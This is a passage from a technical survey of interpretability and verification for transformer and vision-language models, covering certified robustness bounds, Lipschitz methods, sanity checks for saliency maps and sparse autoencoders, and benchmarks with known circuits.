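Zhou generated simple pictures of coloured shapes with questions of seven types, such as counting and comparing. An SAE on layer 21 supplied 32,768 features, from which Zhou selected two sets. The "pattern" set contains features that are more active for one type of task than for the others. The "global" set contains features that are more active for reasoning questions than for plain captioning. The intervention multiplies the activations $z_j$ of the chosen set $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ at the image tokens,

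$$h'=h+\sum_{j\in S}(\lambda-1)\,z_j\,d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. Zhou used $\lambda=2$ for the pattern set and $\lambda=0.5$ for the two sets together, so that both interventions changed the embeddings by the same amount. The table shows the results on 1,500 questions each from the synthetic test and four existing benchmarks.

| Test | Unchanged accuracy (%) | Pattern set, λ = 2 (points) | Both sets, λ = 0.5 (points) |
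|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 70.6 | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| NLVR2 | 89.5 | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR | 82.8 | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7 | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR | 53.2 | +1.53 | −2.68 |

Zhou interprets the right-hand column as evidence that two sets of features that each help with reasoning interfere with each other when combined. But the experiment doubled activations (a factor of 2) when it changed one set and halved them (a factor of 0.5) when it changed both. If the features are useful, halving them should lower accuracy even if the two sets are independent, so the table doesn't distinguish interference from loss of information.

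Zhou's explanation for the interference also fits the numbers poorly. Zhou argues that the average changes from the two sets, which point partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.33), cancel and leave mostly noise. But two vectors of length 1 with that cosine have a sum of length $\sqrt{2-0.66}\approx1.16$, well short of cancelling. And if halving both sets changes the embeddings as much as doubling the pattern set, the combined vector must be about twice as long as the pattern set's vector.

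Another result suggests that the code doesn't follow the formula. At layer 10, accuracy fell by 16 points with $\lambda=1$, where the formula changes nothing. One possible reason is that the code replaces the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back. The drop grew to 25.5 points at $\lambda=0.2$ and shrank to 4.7 at $\lambda=2$, which fits the idea that factors below 1 reduce accuracy by weakening useful features.

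The effects on the synthetic test are small. In a separate set of runs with 600 questions each, the combined intervention lowered accuracy by 1.67 points, compared with 0.67 when Zhou shuffled which features belonged to the sets. The larger losses on the other benchmarks are harder to dismiss as noise, but the starting accuracy on SNLI-VE is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something may be wrong with the scoring there. Doubling the pattern set doesn't always help, since it lowered accuracy in one of the three other VLMs that Zhou tried.

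A fair test of whether two sets of features are independent would change each set alone and then both together, all in the same direction, and check whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean that the features conflict, because both sets might supply the same evidence, so that strengthening the second adds nothing.

Other evidence gives stronger reason than Zhou's experiment to doubt that features are independent parts. Superposition requires overlapping directions, and overlap alone weakened the knife signal in the earlier example. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study, all 18 dictionaries from the two SAE types with the fewest active features contained at least one pair of directions with a similarity of about 0.75 or more. In several, the highest similarity was 1.00, so two features had practically the same direction. Yang and colleagues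 often saw many near-copies of a visual feature active in the same graph. Suppressing only one of these may leave the answer unchanged, as with the backup components described earlier, so near-copies need to be labeled and tested as a group.

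## Mathematical guarantees about a transformer's answers

Every method so far uses evidence only from inputs someone has run through the model. A certificate also covers untested inputs, such as every photo within a small distance of the one in the knife question.

### What the proof has to show

Fix the question, and let $f_a(x)$ be the logit of answer $a$ for photo $x$. If the model gives answer $c$ for the original photo $x_0$, the verifier has to show that

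$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(f_c(x)-f_a(x)\big)>0\quad\text{for every other answer } a .$$

Here $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so $\epsilon=1/255$ lets each value move by one step. For a VLM whose answer has several tokens, the condition must hold at each token.

There are too many photos to check one at a time. A photo from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel images, has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are $3^{3072}$ possible photos, or roughly $10^{1466}$. Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard even for simple networks, so nobody expects a method that is always fast.

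Verifiers therefore compute a number guaranteed not to exceed the minimum. If this lower bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, either some nearby photo changes the answer or the bound is too loose. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call the second case a false alarm.

### Bound propagation

The simplest way to get a lower bound is to replace every number in the model with an interval and carry the intervals through the layers. This is quick but discards information about how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose a quantity $x$ varies between −1 and 1 over the allowed photos. It determines two hidden values, $a=2x$ and $b=x$, and "No" leads "Yes" by $1.5+a-b$. With intervals, $a$ can be as low as −2 and $b$ as high as 1, so the lower bound on the lead is −1.5 and the proof fails.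 But $a$ and $b$ can't take those values together. Writing both in terms of $x$ gives a lead of $1.5+x$, which is at least 0.5.

Linear bound propagation keeps such expressions instead of plain intervals. It is exact for layers that only multiply by fixed weights and add. For other operations, it uses one line as a lower bound and another as an upper bound. For example, the activation function $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$ lies between $0$ and $0.75(z+1)$ when $z$ is between −1 and 3. Each of these approximations adds slack, which accumulates through the layers.

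### Why attention is harder

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers. An ordinary layer multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. For $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, they bound the product by two planes:

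$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y .$$

The left side follows from multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the bounds become $0\le xy\le x$. The lower bound is off by 1 when $x=y=1$. Another valid lower bound, $x+y-1$, is exact there but off by 1 when $x=y=0$. Liu, Zhang and Zhao use both lower bounds, writing the larger of the two as a ReLU so that existing techniques for ReLU networks apply. In 1,400 tests on text classifiers, their method was more precise than the 2020 method in most cases, but they didn't compare it with newer verifiers.

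The softmax is difficult because its numerator and denominator share terms. Take two tokens with scores $s_1$ in $[1,2]$ and $s_2$ in $[0,1]$. The first token's weight is

$$w_1=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}} .$$

The difference $s_1-s_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator (2.72 to 7.39) and the denominator (3.72 to 10.11) separately, it gets a range of 0.27 to 1.99, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The upper bound is too high because it uses $s_1=2$ in the numerator and $s_1=1$ in the denominator.

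Even with the right range for each weight, the calculated range for the head's output can be too wide. Suppose the first token's value is a height of 0.2 and the second's is 0.9. Treating the two weights as independent puts the output between 0.21 and 0.63, because it allows both weights to be large at once. The true range is 0.28 to 0.55. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute this range exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. They prove that the output is lowest or highest when each score is at an end of its interval. Their method sorts the $K$ tokens by value, then checks only $K+1$ combinations of these endpoints instead of $2^K$.

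The tests used small attention models that classify handwritten digits. With $\epsilon=0.03$ and only 0s and 1s to tell apart, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

No method can get a better bound from separate intervals for the scores, but scores often vary together. If a brighter photo raises both scores equally, so that $s_1=1.5+0.5\alpha$ and $s_2=0.5+0.5\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, their difference is always 1 and the first weight is always 0.73. A zonotope can represent this relationship between the scores. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Here the centre is $(1.5,0.5)$ and the only direction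 is $(0.5,0.5)$.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, which propagates zonotopes through the whole model. The distances it certified were on average 28 times larger than those certified by the best earlier method.

Attention also makes every output token depend on every input token. If a verifier traces bounds backwards between all pairs of tokens, its work grows with the square of the number of tokens. Shi and colleagues avoid this by writing the output of attention directly in terms of the changed input tokens and tracing bounds backwards only through the other layers, where tokens don't mix. On small models, their method took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180 and gave almost the same bounds. It saves the most time when few tokens change, as in their tests, which changed only one or two words. Changing all the pixels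 of a photo affects every patch, so the method saves less there.

### What verifiers have certified

The 2020 experiments used sentiment classifiers with up to three layers. The table shows results for Yelp reviews when one word's embedding may change. Distance is the Euclidean length of that change, and each number is an average over ten correctly classified reviews.

| Layers | Distance certified with intervals | Distance certified with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
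|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column hardly changes with depth, so the deeper models seem nearly as robust as the shallower ones. The certified distance shrinks mainly because the bounds get looser. Shi and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation to make the models easier to verify. They considered large pretrained models such as BERT out of reach.

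One way to tighten loose bounds is to split the problem into cases. In the two-token example, the crude method bounds the weight between 0.27 and 1.99. Splitting the first score's range at 1.5 and repeating the calculation gives 0.38 to 1.21 for the lower half and 0.44 to 1.35 for the upper half, so the weight lies between 0.38 and 1.35. Branch-and-bound repeats such splits, discarding each case it can prove and splitting the rest, until no cases remain or time runs out.

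In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended branch-and-bound from ReLUs to other operations, including the products in attention. They tested their method, GenBaB, on small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon=1/255$ and a limit of 300 seconds per photo. They left out photos that basic linear bounds could already certify and photos for which an attack had found a counterexample.

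| Vision transformer | Photos left | DeepT | Linear bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB certified 73–90% of these hard cases. Nearly all of the gain came from splitting ReLUs, which earlier verifiers could also do. Splitting the other operations certified only one or two more photos per model. Excluding the photos that basic linear bounds could certify also makes DeepT look weaker than it is. The models were trained to resist attacks. Without such training, verification usually fails unless $\epsilon$ is much smaller.

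Each of these models takes only text or only an image. STR-Cert, by Kwiatkowska and co-authors (2024), comes closer to VQA because it certifies models that read text in photos, including a vision transformer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the VLM in many of the earlier experiments, has 32 layers in its language model alone and receives 576 image tokens. If linear bounds loosen as quickly on such a model as they do in the Yelp table, they would be useless at any distance that matters.

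### Checking the verifiers

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition for neural network verification, VNN-COMP, in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knows the right answer for most of the competition's test cases, a weakness that Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tried to address in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. When verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, the organisers take a majority vote. If no verifier finds a counterexample, they treat the case as robust.

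Troxell and colleagues built test cases whose answers they could prove in advance. In one type, an attention head's top-scoring token stays the same throughout the allowed range, and the output can't move far enough to change the class. The test cases exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

GenBaB's evaluation reports that an earlier verifier certified 96 of 100 images on one small network, although attacks showed that at most 92 could be correctly certified. If both results came from the same settings, at least four of those certificates are wrong. Rounding could also cause errors, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic, while verifiers and models usually run with rounded numbers.

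### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different approach limits the model's sensitivity as a whole. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y .$$

Suppose the model's logits have Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance. If the leading logit is ahead by more than $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, no change to the input of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$ can alter the answer. The usual test for colour images takes $\epsilon=36/255$, so the lead has to exceed about $0.2L$. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo, moves each colour value by about 0.65 of a step on the 0–255 scale.

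Standard dot-product attention has no such constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. A small example shows why. Take three tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $x$, $a$ and $-a$, and let each number serve as query, key and value. For the first token, attention outputs

$$\frac{x e^{x^2}+a e^{ax}-a e^{-ax}}{e^{x^2}+e^{ax}+e^{-ax}} .$$

At $x=0$, the slope with respect to $x$ is $(2a^2+1)/3$, which is 67 for $a=10$ and grows without limit as $a$ increases. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite bound on the slope may still exist for real photos, but it can be far too large to be useful.

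Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and using the same matrix to produce both. In the example, when $x=0$, the first token now has a score of 0 with itself and $-a^2$ with each of the others. For large $a$, it attends almost only to itself, and the slope stays close to 1.

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) put this attention into vision transformers, then alternated between shrinking the weights and restoring the original layers' outputs. For a CIFAR-10 model, this lowered the bound on $L$ from $8.2\times10^{16}$ to 9.1, so the required lead fell from about $1.6\times10^{16}$ to 1.8. Accuracy on unchanged photos fell from 81.4% to 75.1%, and the model was both right and certified on 33.1% of photos.

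The method works badly on larger models. Of 14 models pretrained on ImageNet, it produced certificates for only the two smallest, with certified accuracies of 21.7% and 17.3%. For the largest, the bound on $L$ was still $1.7\times10^{9}$.

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) presents a model without attention. The model exchanges information between patches by shifting part of each embedding to neighbouring positions. The table compares the model's best versions with CertViT and with CHORD LiResNet, a convolutional network. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy on unchanged photos, then certified accuracy.

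| Dataset | CertViT | LipShiFT | CHORD LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1 / 33.1 | 73.6 / 65.2 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 62.1 / 50.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.3 / 2.3 | 36.2 / 28.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

LipShiFT certifies many more photos than CertViT, but it is also a much larger model. It has 49 million parameters, while the CertViT models have 4.1 to 9.1 million according to CertViT's own table. Menon and colleagues list the CertViT models at ten times those sizes, 41 to 91 million.

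They also multiply LipShiFT's Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and does nothing when the model answers, so it isn't clear that the smaller constant still limits the model's sensitivity. The convolutional network does better than both on every measure. LipShiFT also removes attention, which is a drawback for a researcher who wants to understand it.

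Adding random noise makes it possible to certify a model's answers without bounding each layer. The model answers many times with different noise, and the certificate applies to the average output. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a result from privacy research to certify an answer if its average score is far enough above the others, after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee holds with a stated probability, because sampling can only estimate the average, and it applies to the noisy, averaged model, not the original one.

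### What no verifier can decide

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved a more basic limit in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). For encoders as theorists usually define them, with inputs of any length and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can take any encoder and decide whether some input makes it accept. Such an algorithm could check, for instance, whether a model ever gives a forbidden answer.

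The problem becomes decidable for real models, which use fixed-width numbers, but it can still take exponential time in the worst case. Finding small circuits in a network is also computationally hard. The undecidability result doesn't apply to a VQA model with a maximum input size, because such a model has only finitely many inputs and one could in principle try them all.

### The answer, the reasoning and the scene

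A robustness certificate doesn't show that an answer is well founded, and in VQA, stability can even conflict with sound reasoning. A model that answers from the question's wording alone can be certified for every image because its answer doesn't depend on the pixels, whereas one that compares the knife's height with the middle of the photo is harder to certify because it has to respond to the pixels that show the knife. Selecting VQA models by certified distance alone would therefore favour models that ignore the image.

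The set of photos covered by the proof also differs from the set a person would say show the same scene. If the camera moves slightly, the edges of the knife shift by a pixel or two, and colour values there can change by far more than one step. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore compute bounds for ranges of rotation, scaling and similar transformations. This extends certificates to changes with a known formula, but no formula describes all the ways another photo of this kitchen could differ.

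The same problem arises with questions, because most points close to a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. DeepT avoids this by certifying sentences in which any word may be replaced by one of its synonyms, but somebody has to supply the list of synonyms, and that list determines which wordings count as the same question.

### Proofs about the mechanism

Some researchers have tried to prove statements about a transformer's internal steps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of attention, such as which token gets the largest weight. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that the top token's score stays higher than the others.

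Earlier researchers had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. In tests on 60 unchanged sentences, head 0.10 showed this pattern in all 60 and head 0.1 in 36. When every number in the input embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified that the top token would stay the same in all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but in only one for head 0.1.

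Zhang and colleagues conclude that head 0.10 is much more robust than head 0.1. The result is strong evidence that head 0.10 is stable but weaker evidence that head 0.1 is fragile, because a certificate can fail even when a head is stable. The changes are also tiny. By their calibration for BERT-tiny, a small text classifier, even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word.

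Beyond the first layer, the main results use sampling to estimate the error from treating the earlier layers as linear, then multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. This isn't a proof, although 450 checks found no counterexample. The method also has a provable fallback, with looser bounds. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

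Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a model's mechanism to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They studied transformers with one attention head and no feed-forward network, trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, one can run the model on all $64^4\approx16.8$ million lists. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model finds the largest number, and the number of runs multiplies by 64 with each extra number in the list.

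The models work roughly by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. In a simplified version, suppose a number's attention score depends only on the number and rises with it, and that 50 scores at least 3 more than any smaller number. If 50 is the largest number and appears once, its weight is at least

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+3}\approx0.87 .$$

This single calculation covers 500,000 lists, because the 50 can be in any of four positions and there are $50^3$ ways to fill the other three with numbers from 0 to 49. A second calculation can then check that a weight of 0.87 is enough for the model to output 50.

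Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracies. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to evaluate an explanation without relying on whether people find it convincing. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof checks every assumption against the weights.

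The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. In a trained model, scores don't rise perfectly with the numbers, and the copying step adds small errors. These errors have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each. The worst cases add up even if the actual errors mostly cancel, so the guarantee could become too weak to be useful for a model with many layers.

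## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

If a heat map and a circuit give different accounts of why a VQA model answered "No", nobody can look up the true computation to see which is right. Researchers can instead test the methods on models they have prepared so that they know part of the answer in advance. Some of these models have random weights and have learned nothing, some follow a program the researchers chose, and others rely on a shortcut the researchers planted.

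### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A heat map that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photos, and smaller networks for digits and clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks predicted those labels for more than 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorising. If a method gives similar maps for such a network and one trained on the true labels, the maps can't show how the images relate to their labels.

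Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1). If the gradients are (3, −2, 2, −1) for the trained network and (−1, 4, −3, 1) for the random one, the maps are (0, 0, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −3, 1). These maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, but they give identical rankings if the signs are ignored, because the dark background pixels get zero whatever their gradients are. In the experiments too, the outline of the bird survived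 in these maps while the signed correlation dropped to about zero.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a good method should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by this test. One of its similarity measures contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so a method that outputs pure noise gets nearly the best possible score.

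Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also correct. Suppose the network is $g(\phi(x))$ and only the upper part $g$ is randomised. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both times. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34, a convolutional network whose layers add to a running total as a transformer's do, left the logits clearly correlated with the originals, so the model had changed less than the test assumes.

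Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the photo and measured the effect on the prediction. They treat this as a reason to distrust the randomisation test. Another possible explanation is that in photos with one main object, the object's outline usually marks the area that matters to the prediction. A method could then do well on these tests without using much of what the upper layers have learned.

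*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems a fair verdict on the dispute. A map can't explain what the model learned if it stays the same after all the weights have changed, but passing this check doesn't show that the map is right. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, so most methods in current use would probably pass.

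Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. GradCAM, for example, was much less robust on transformers with global attention, and attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies the weight test to vision transformers as well. It reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a map whose values had all changed sign would count as unchanged.

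### Readable features in untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. For 100 features in each SAE, a language model used the texts that activated each feature most to describe it. The model then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

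In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it occurred.

That control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives the word "banana" the same initial embedding each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "banana" and is accurately described as "the word banana". Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference.

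The effect isn't universal. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear gaps in a one-layer transformer and in models trained on chess games. The objection also doesn't apply to tests that measure how changing a feature affects the model's answer, because an untrained model has no sensible answers to change.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) closed that gap by using a trained model and randomising part of the SAE. In one version, the feature directions stay random and the SAE learns only when to use them. In another, the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random. A third, "soft-frozen" version lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at least 0.8. The table gives results for one type of SAE in layer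 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model.

| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random activation weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The second test covers concepts such as sentiment and programming languages. Guessing would score 0.5 on it. The last test checks, for example, whether swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the trained version scored 0.90.

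Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every measure. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its random start $r$ can have the form $0.8\,r+0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a true feature is almost perpendicular to $r$, so training can point $u$ at it and reach a similarity of about 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions. The stricter baselines are better evidence, and they still do well enough to show that a respectable score on these tests requires little learning about the model's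 features.

A further experiment used synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The most common 9% of features accounted for nearly 60% of all activity, which helps explain how a reconstruction can look good even when the SAE has missed most of the features. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them and another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

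For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compare features only by eye. They place images that activate trained CLIP features beside images that activate features of SAEs with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Transformers with a known program

Testing a method on a model with random weights can show that it finds too much, but checking that it finds the right mechanism requires a model whose mechanism is known. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward network marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and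 1/2. A circuit-finding method run on this model should return only that network and that head.

Compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own coordinates, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained model. InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), instead uses transformers trained to follow a chosen program.

Suppose the program adds two numbers and the researchers want head 1 to hold the first number. They run the model on 2 + 3 and on 5 + 1, then copy head 1's output from the second run into the first run. They train the model to answer 8, the result of 5 + 3. They also copy the outputs of components outside the intended circuit, and train the model to keep answering 5 in that case. The finished weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but the researchers still know which components perform the addition.

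The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four text tasks and five models, one of them from InterpBench. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution patching and methods that train a mask to switch parts of the model on or off. The best method for finding where a model stores a particular variable was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that patching them has the effect the program predicts. SAE features did no better than single neurons.

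These rankings need some care, because only the InterpBench model has a known circuit. For the other four models, the benchmark measures how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, not whether it matches the true circuit. Distributed alignment search also trains on the kind of patching effect that the benchmark measures, which can lead it to find directions the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace illusion.

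Existing tests for images mostly concern the input. Nishankar and colleagues list two with synthetic pictures. CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) is a VQA test, with questions such as what colour a particular sphere is among several shapes. Since software generated the scene, the researchers know which object contains the evidence and can check whether a heat map highlights it. But a model that takes a shortcut may use other evidence, and a heat map that faithfully showed this would get a low score. CLEVR-XAI's tests also used convolutional networks, not transformers.

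FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids part of this problem. Its cartoon birds have removable beaks, wings and feet, so researchers can compare a part's score with the effect of removing it. The paper makes this comparison for a plain vision transformer, among other models. Neither test contains a model whose internal program is known. But InterpBench's training method is not inherently limited to text, and researchers could use it to make a particular head in a small VQA model encode the knife's height.

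### Planted shortcuts

A method that helps researchers find a shortcut they already suspect might be useless to someone who doesn't suspect it. In the Waterbirds experiment, for example, the researchers knew that CLIP relied on backgrounds, so they removed heads labelled with places.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where the user doesn't know which spurious signal to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photos after adding a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the added signal, they added it to test images of other classes and checked that the predictions changed.

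They then checked whether the shortcut model's heat map highlights the signal in images that contain it. Such highlighting helps a user who knows what to look for. Next, they compared the shortcut model's maps with a normal model's on images without the signal. If the maps look alike, a user with ordinary test images has no reason to suspect a shortcut. Finally, they gave the normal model images with the signal. If its map also highlights the signal, the user gets a false alarm.

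Heat maps could reveal a visible signal to someone who knew about it, but none of the methods worked reliably when the user did not. Blur was especially hard to detect because a heat map can highlight the background without showing that the model relies on its sharpness. Some heat maps also made normal models appear to rely on the signal. The study included methods that rank training images by influence and methods that test for a named concept. The concept methods are limited here because the user has to name the concept before testing for it.

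This result is more discouraging for VQA than the random-weight tests are, because unknown shortcuts are the main reason to look inside VQA models. The tests used convolutional models and didn't cover patching or circuits. But a patching experiment also starts from a hypothesis about what to change, so it would face a similar difficulty.

### Several explanations for one network

The tests with known programs assume there is one right answer to recover. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right output for every input, with an average of more than 500 possible logic-gate interpretations per circuit. They also started from an algorithm and looked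 for activations that matched it. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places.

An invented network shows how this can happen. Four hidden units compute "a or b", "a and b", "a but not b" and "b but not a" from inputs $a$ and $b$. Call them $h_1$ to $h_4$, and let the output be 1 if

$$h_1-h_2+h_3+h_4>0.5 .$$

The sum is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Deleting $h_3$ and $h_4$ changes the sum to 1 or 0, so the answers stay correct. Deleting $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead also keeps them correct. The network therefore contains two sufficient circuits that share no hidden units and use different logic. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in VLMs, where parts of the text and image circuits could replace each other.

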